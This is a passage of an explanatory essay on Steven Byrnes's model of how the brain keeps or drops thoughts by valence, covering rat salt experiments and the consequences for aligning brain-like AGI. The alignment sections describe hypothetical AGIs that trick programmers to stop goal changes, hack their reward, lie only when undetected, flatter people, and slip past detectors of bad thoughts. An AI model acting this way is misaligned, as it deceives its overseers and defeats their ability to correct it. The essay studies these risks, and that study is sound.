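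He still stands by his arguments for why a brain would benefit from several kinds of training signal. He is also more confident about the role of context in the striatum than about the rest of the loop model. He compares the striatum to the last hidden layer of an artificial neural network, and the pallidum and substantia nigra, which have far fewer neurons, to the network's outputs.

### How a thought survives in the present model

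Byrnes's current account can be stated with little mention of the loops. He presents it as his own belief and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree. It starts with the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, settling on a thought. By "thought" he means whatever the cortex as a whole is doing at that moment, such as making a plan, recalling a memory or whistling a tune. What a person senses and knows limits which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely think that they are diving off Madagascar, and nobody can imagine an octagon that is both still and spinning. An itch can also enter a thought involuntarily. Within these limits, learning from past rewards influences which thought comes up.

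The Thought Assessors then score the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as whether the person is about to taste something sweet, cry or release the stress hormone cortisol. Their predictions can be based on activity anywhere in the Thought Generator. If thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain have often come before tears, the assessor for crying learns to respond to the neurons that represent those kittens, even when the person only imagines them.

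Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard. The scorecard lets innate circuitry respond to what an individual has learned, even though genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent, say, an ice cream shop. For example, genes can specify a circuit that responds to "something sweet is coming", provided that a learned predictor supplies the signal.

Next, the Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and other bodily states to produce the actual valence, a signal of whether the thought is good or bad overall. The subsystem sometimes largely copies the striatum's learned guess and sometimes overrides it.

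If a thought's valence is strongly positive, the thought becomes stronger, stays active, and can trigger movements and further thoughts. If it is strongly negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another. Byrnes speculates that if the valence were permanently positive, every plan would seem excellent, which he compares to mania, and that if it were permanently negative, every thought would seem worth abandoning, which he compares to depression. He adds that he is no expert on either condition.

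This keep-or-discard step resembles how the basal ganglia are thought to release one action and block the rest. However, the Sheffield model compares many saliences at once, while the Steering Subsystem evaluates one thought at a time.

### The gym or the café

Byrnes thinks the brain uses both kinds of comparison. His example is a person who thinks "I'll go to the gym" and then "what if I went to the café instead?"

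Before the thought of the gym formed, pieces of several possible thoughts may have been competing in the cortex. Byrnes accepts that loops help settle this competition, much as Stephan Guyenet describes for the lamprey in *The Hungry Brain*. Each region of the lamprey's equivalent of the cortex has a loop for a particular behaviour, such as tracking prey or clinging to a rock. All the regions can signal together, so the comparison is simultaneous.

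The person compares the gym and the café one after the other. The thought of the gym is already established when the thought of the café replaces it and gets its own valence. If the café seems better, that thought stays and the person sets off. If it seems worse, the thought weakens and another replaces it, quite possibly the thought of the gym again.

The two thoughts are never active together, so when the brain judges the café, it needs some trace of how good the gym seemed. Byrnes calls this comparison implicit and suggests it evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally tumbles into a new random direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving and more often when they are getting worse, so on average it ends up somewhere better. It only has to detect whether conditions have improved, without comparing two destinations.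 A brain could similarly keep a new thought if the valence rises and drop it if the valence falls.

Sequential comparison can miss the option a person would prefer. In the Sheffield model, every action has a salience, so the most salient one always competes, but in Byrnes's model an option cannot win until it has come to mind. Someone who never thinks of the café will go to the gym, even if they would have much preferred coffee.

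### Why whole thoughts take turns

Byrnes argues that the brain compares thoughts sequentially mainly because different thoughts use the same neurons. The thought of going to the café involves a place, a route, a purpose and perhaps a friend, so it is a pattern spread across much of the cortex. The thought of going to the gym is a different pattern across many of the same neurons. If four neurons represented the gym as on, on, off, off and the café as on, off, on, off, then having both thoughts at once would require the second and third neurons to each be both on and off.

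He compares the cortex to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. When the network is given part of a memory, its units push one another towards the complete pattern. The network can store many memories but settle into only one at a time.

Byrnes cites animal evidence from Johnson and Redish, who in 2007 recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. Some neurons there fire when a rat is in a particular place. While a rat paused at the fork, neurons for places along one path became active, followed by neurons for places along the other. This is good evidence that a rat can represent two options in turn, but it does not show that the rat's brain gave each a valence or that the loops helped choose between them.

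He also cites a 2021 computational model of complex human decisions by Herd and colleagues. In their model, the brain first proposes a plan. Other areas may then predict its likely results, which makes the decision more accurate but slower. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan according to how similar plans have turned out, and a critic compares the outcome with expectations and produces dopamine to train the system. The model shows that a brain could make decisions one plan at a time. But Herd and colleagues started from the hypothesis that complex decisions work much like the selection of actions in animals, so their model isn't independent evidence for it. They also assign the accept-or-reject step to the basal ganglia, whereas Byrnes assigns the final decision to the Steering Subsystem.

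Byrnes relies mostly on introspection. People notice themselves thinking of one option and then another, which is fair evidence about humans. He extends the claim to all vertebrates, though he admits that he doesn't know much about ancient fish. His example is a hypothetical fish that is swimming left towards its cave when it briefly thinks of turning right to a reef. If it rejects the idea, an observer might see only a slight twitch to the right.

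### Where competing thoughts come from

One reader asked whether the competitors in the simultaneous stage were "proto-thoughts", and why they could be active together if full thoughts could not. Byrnes answered that weak activity can stay within a tiny part of the cortex, where it barely disturbs the established pattern. It may then die out, or spread for about a tenth of a second until it displaces that pattern and becomes the new thought. Even a small group of neurons can explore several possibilities only briefly before one wins.

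He counts the weak activity as part of the current thought, so he did not adopt the reader's term. He suggested that at a given moment the cortex might be 95% stable pattern and 5% scattered activity. For example, the black border of a laptop screen is part of the user's current thought even when they aren't paying attention to it, but it takes up much more of the cortex when they are.

This answer makes the two kinds of comparison compatible, because loops help choose between local fragments while valence determines whether a whole thought lasts. But it also makes "one thought at a time" partly true by definition, since the cortex can have only one overall pattern of activity at any moment. Experiments could still test the claim that two large, stable patterns for different plans cannot coexist. In Byrnes's account, the cortex also has to make the fragments that win in separate loops fit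 together. In 2021 he had already set aside the question of how the cortex finds its proposals, so the loops were not meant to explain where new ideas come from.

### The anatomy that remains

Byrnes thinks that most of the striatum, along with a few related areas, produces the valence guess and similar guesses for more specialised kinds of learning. A smaller part, including parts of the amygdala, contains the assessors for bodily reactions. Their signals go to the globus pallidus, the substantia nigra and the hypothalamus, and dopamine neurons carry the training signals back. He calls this account "elegantly compatible" with CBGTC loops, but omits the details and says he has no decisive proof. Compatibility is weak evidence, because the same wiring also fits theories in which the loops control vigour or the form of a movement.

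In June 2026 he added that a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues is probably closer to his view than anything else in the literature, though definitely not a perfect match. Lee and colleagues wanted to explain why dopamine neurons behave so differently from one another. In an earlier experiment, mice ran through a virtual maze and earned a reward by turning towards the side where they had seen more towers. Before the turn, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to the angle of its view and some to towers on one side. When the reward came, they responded much more alike.

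The explanation starts from the partly separate routes that run from the cortex through the striatum to the dopamine neurons. Lee and colleagues divide the predicted value among N channels, each based on one feature of the situation, and give each channel its own prediction error:

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

Suppose there are two channels and γ is 1. As a mouse passes a tower, the value in one channel rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the value in the other falls from 0.4 to 0.3. No reward has arrived, so the errors are 0.3 and −0.1, and the two dopamine neurons respond in opposite ways. The errors sum to 0.2, which equals the rise in total value from 0.6 to 0.8. When a reward does arrive, every channel gets an equal share of it, so the neurons respond similarly.

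To test this, Lee and colleagues trained an artificial agent with 64 features on the same maze and reexamined the recordings from the mice. If a neuron that prefers towers on the left only detects them, it should respond equally to all of them. If it carries part of a prediction error, it should respond more when more towers have already appeared on the left, because another tower there makes a correct choice more likely. Both the neurons and the agent showed the pattern expected of a prediction error.

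*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports a result that fits the model. The dopamine neurons that project to one part of the striatum responded to visual features, and that part of the striatum receives input from the visual cortex and responds to images even before training. According to the paper, the dopamine neurons might instead get their visual signals from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, in which case the match with the striatum would not come from the basal ganglia.

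These findings support Byrnes's idea that many striatal channels contribute to one overall judgement of value. They are weaker evidence about how the brain selects thoughts. Lee and colleagues' model has no counterpart to the innate circuit that, in Byrnes's account, can overrule the learned guess, and their mice were choosing between left and right. The circuit they model also returns through dopamine neurons rather than the thalamus. The model describes how the striatum learns what to value, and a brain could learn this way whether or not the loops select its thoughts.

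## What this implies for steering an AGI's motivations

If valence determines which thoughts survive, whoever controls the source of valence strongly influences what an agent wants. In a brain-like AGI, that would be the programmers who write its Steering Subsystem. Their control would be partly indirect, though, because in Byrnes's account the valence of a thought is usually a guess that the agent has learned to make.

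### Going upstairs for a sweater

Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels cold downstairs and thinks of going upstairs to put on a cosy sweater. The walk takes thirty seconds, and nothing pleasant happens on the way. The Steering Subsystem has no evidence of its own about the plan, so it copies the striatum's learned guess, which is positive, and the person keeps climbing. Byrnes calls this deferring to the predictor. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch produce a positive valence regardless of the guess. He calls this an override.

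Overrides are what tie the guess to real outcomes. If R is the valence that an override imposes, the prediction errors are roughly:

- while deferring: δ = V(next) − V(now)
- at an override: δ = R − V(now)

Suppose R is 1 and the person has never fetched this sweater, so V starts at 0. On the first trip, V stays at 0 on the stairs, and the only error comes when the person puts the sweater on. If learning moved back by one step of 0.3 seconds per trip, it would take about a hundred trips to reach the bottom of the stairs. Byrnes thinks one trip can be enough. The thought "I'm getting my sweater" is active both on the stairs and at the end, so linking it to a good outcome raises V at both points.

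In textbook reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the discounted sum of all future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Byrnes thinks the brain's estimate is closer to the valence of the next override alone. Suppose a stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second and γ is 1. The textbook value is −20 if the pain lasts twenty seconds and −40 if it lasts forty, while the next-override value is −1 in both cases. Byrnes says he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and soon can't remember which was which. This is weak evidence, and he accepts that a more complicated reward function could also make the textbook version fit.

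Byrnes argues that an agent that looks only to the next override need not be short-sighted. If eating a jelly bean now meant that a monster would bite its arm off tomorrow, thinking about the monster would make the whole plan seem bad immediately, so the agent's foresight depends on which consequences come to mind.

One reader asked Byrnes whether, during deferral, all the information that determines which thoughts survive comes from the learned part of the brain, and he answered that it basically does. A programmer's code would therefore influence the agent mostly indirectly, by training the guesses that control the agent between overrides.

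### Rats that changed their minds about salt

In rats, a change in the body's state can abruptly reverse a learned aversion. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put 12 rats in a box where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever was always followed by a squirt of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever.

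Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without squirts. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made levers attractive. When their sodium levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

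These rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting, so learning from past outcomes cannot explain the change by itself. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates a cue's pull at each encounter. In simplified form, the pull is the cue's learned value plus the natural logarithm of a factor κ, which represents the brain's current state. If the learned value is −2 and κ is 1, as in training, the pull is −2. If salt shortage raises κ to 20, the pull becomes about −2 + 3 = 1.

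Byrnes gives a different explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). It replaced his earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he now considers full of mistakes. He thinks the rats' Thought Assessors predicted the taste of salt both before and after the injections, but the Steering Subsystem responded differently afterward because an innate rule makes salt good for an animal that lacks it. This rule overrode the learned guess that the lever was bad.

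He contrasts this with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that the rats expected sugar water but that no predictor passed this on to the Steering Subsystem as "thirst is about to end". The delay may explain why, since the thirsty rats had to walk to the drink and open a flap, whereas the salt in the other experiment arrived the moment the lever withdrew.

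The salt experiment strongly supports the reversal but is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's explanation of it. He concedes that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and may have learned that salty food helps. But if he is right, programmers could immediately change what an agent pursues by changing one rule, without retraining, provided that some predictor supplied the information the rule requires.

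### What programmers could change

Byrnes considers the reward function the most important thing for programmers to get right. In his model, it determines when the Steering Subsystem overrides the learned guess and what valence it imposes. *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when the code rewards something other than what the designers want, and inner alignment fails when the agent's learned guesses don't match the code.

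Outer alignment is hard because code rewards exactly what it measures. One program learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game. If people rewarded an AGI by pressing a button, it might torture them until they pressed it. Byrnes thinks nobody has any idea how to turn a 700-page book on ethical behaviour into code that produces the right rewards.

Inner alignment can fail even if the code is right. Suppose programmers penalise every lie they catch. The agent could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, and both lessons fit its experience equally well. They lead to different choices only when the agent thinks of a lie that nobody will detect. The agent's learned predictions of reward are least reliable for new ideas like this one, and new ideas are much of what people would want an AGI for. Perfect predictions would not be safe either, because the agent would see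 that it could get the most reward by hacking into its own reward function.

Today, when an agent learns the wrong thing, programmers switch it off, edit the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once agents can plan around it. Suppose an AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer about to change its goal. Letting her do so would mean less progress on cancer, so that thought gets a negative valence and is discarded, while the thought of tricking her gets a positive valence and is kept. The danger comes from the normal working of the step that keeps or discards thoughts.

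Programmers could also choose the environment in which the agent learns. Byrnes doubts this would have a lasting effect, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left, just as a child who moves to a distant city adopts habits that suit life there, whatever the parents taught. He would mostly ignore the childhood environment when predicting how an AGI behaves after years in the real world. This seems too strong, since he also expects many agents to protect their goals from change. If an agent began doing that early, its childhood environment could matter a great deal.

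Programmers could also choose what the Thought Assessors predict. They could replace predictors of cortisol or sweetness with, say, a predictor of whether a plan is honest, trained on examples that they label. The Steering Subsystem could then reward honest plans directly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma for this approach, with two outcomes that he finds unacceptable. If programmers keep supplying labels, the agent will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technologies, where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned from the earlier labels will no longer mean what it did.

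### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Almost all reward functions in the research literature depend on what an agent does or on the state of the world, such as whether it has won at chess. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" rewards, after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts. He believes they would always lead to severe misalignment in a brain-like AGI. An honest agent and a perfect liar behave the same way, so a reward based only on behaviour cannot favour the honest one. A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts could penalise a plan to deceive before the agent acted on it.

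Such a reward needs a way to read thoughts. The Thought Assessors already do this crudely, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, might do it better. But training an agent against a detector of bad thoughts can also teach it bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes accepts that many plans of this kind will fail. Rewarding thoughts isn't safe in itself, either. Curiosity, for example, is a reward for a state of mind, and a sufficiently curious AGI might care more about the digits of π than about people.

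He also rejects the idea that interpretability alone would make brain-like AGI safe, though he supports it as one part of a plan. People might never understand some of what the AGI had learned, such as the many small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if they could understand any one item, there would be millions, and the AGI would keep changing as it learned. Pausing it for each inspection would also let a less careful company get ahead. Automated tools might help with the volume, and regulation could reduce the pressure to hurry, so these objections are less decisive than his worries about the reward function.

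### Why reason would not hold the drives in check

Byrnes disputes the hope that a sufficiently wise AGI would overrule a bad reward function, as an intelligent cortex is supposed to restrain primitive drives in people. He argues that any chain of reasons must end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling comes from an innate drive. A hunger striker may feel that the desire to eat is an urge while the desire for freedom comes from reason. On his account, though, an innate drive must also explain why the striker cares about freedom rather than about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills.

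He adds that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards, would act randomly forever if every reward were zero. This supports the claim that this type of learning agent needs some reward to develop any motivation. But it does not show which innate drives lead to a love of freedom, and nobody has traced that path in the brain. Byrnes also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, but these fall far short of explaining a hunger strike.

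In his view, the two subsystems are more like interlocking gears than rival agents. The Learning Subsystem might generate a plan to change how the Steering Subsystem works, and the Steering Subsystem's fixed rules might rate that plan very highly once the Thought Assessors had scored it. Neither subsystem would have outwitted the other, because the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand itself or have a goal of staying as it is. Programmers therefore could not rely on the reward function to protect itself.

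### Borrowing from human social instincts

Byrnes concludes that nobody knows a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI safe. In 2025 he called for a field of reward function design, because researchers have put far more work into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. He thinks the few useful ideas so far include curiosity, extra rewards for intermediate steps, and inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and he wants dozens more.

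His own work starts from the human drives that sometimes produce kindness. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire thinks well of us, and he believes it grows into pride, honesty and respect for social norms. Both rewards depend on what a person is thinking, so neither is a behaviorist reward. The brain circuit he proposes for them is a hypothesis.

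Byrnes would not copy the human drives for sympathy and approval into an AGI unchanged. With sympathy alone, an AGI might put everyone on a heroin drip, and it might sympathize with teddy bears or fail to sympathize with some people. The drive for approval is meant to counter the first problem, but an AGI that craved approval could flatter people or alter their brains. Humans also behave well partly because they might get caught, and a far more powerful agent would have little to fear from that. After long deliberation, Byrnes concluded that pride in one's own virtues can persist despite such an imbalance of power, but only in the right conditions.

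His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that hates being confused, comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, and advises people on how to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. He says, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

### Choosing a goal after the learning

Seth Herd, whose model of human decisions Byrnes cites, proposed a different approach in 2024, in which people let an agent learn about the world first and then choose a suitable concept it has learned as its goal. Byrnes had sketched one version, in which programmers could say "human flourishing" to an AGI, record which of its artificial neurons became active, and give that pattern a strongly positive valence. Herd argues that people can also select a goal for an agent built on a language model by stating it in words the model has already learned.

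The advantage is that people can examine the concept before it becomes a goal, instead of hoping that rewards will create it. But they still have to find the right concept and keep its meaning stable. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and no longer values humans above rocks. He thinks his own version might avoid catastrophe, but is unsure.

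Another critic, Alex Turner, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, and that an agent need not end up wanting reward itself. Byrnes's account allows for this, since what an agent learns to value can differ from what its reward function rewards. They disagree mostly about how well programmers could predict the result. One reader of Byrnes's 2026 post suggested making AGIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over, whatever else they wanted. Byrnes replied that this works only while people control the AGI's resources. He argued that an AGI free to act in the world could take what it wanted with little risk, and that one whose plans needed human approval would propose plans that merely sounded good.

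### Will brain-like AGI come first?

The whole argument matters less if another kind of AI, most obviously a language model, reaches AGI first. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes accepted that language models generally seemed nice, especially those from before developers turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2026 he attributed this to their having learned mostly by imitating human text. He thought the same training limited them, and wrote that they "can't really 'figure things out' beyond the human distribution".

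That limit is hard to defend in late 2026. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for connecting a network with the least total weight, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that an OpenAI model had produced the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In January, Byrnes also set a different test, which was to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. The new algorithm does not show whether current models could do that.

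The progress also affects his reasons for thinking language models are comparatively safe. If their new abilities come more from reinforcement learning than from imitation, the niceness he attributed to imitation may fade, and his warnings about reward may apply to them too. His argument would then matter even if nobody built a brain-like AGI.

### How much of this depends on the loops

Very little of the safety argument depends on CBGTC loops. It requires an agent that learns to guess how good its thoughts are, a reward function that corrects those guesses, and a mechanism that keeps good thoughts and drops bad ones. Programmers could build all three without copying the brain's wiring. Byrnes withdrew his passage on the loops in 2024 without having to retract his warnings about reward.

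Explaining the salt experiment does not require his version of the anatomy either. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* uses salt appetite as an example in a model where the body's state directly changes which action the basal ganglia select. The model does not need a separate Steering Subsystem to overrule a learned guess.

The loops could still matter to someone copying the brain closely. If the loops choose thoughts mainly by comparing learned saliences, with little innate override, a reward function would have less immediate control than Byrnes supposes and would have to work through slow retraining. If they control only the vigour of movement, his keep-or-discard step must happen elsewhere in the brain. Either finding would change his account of how people come to want things, but programmers would still have to decide what to reward.
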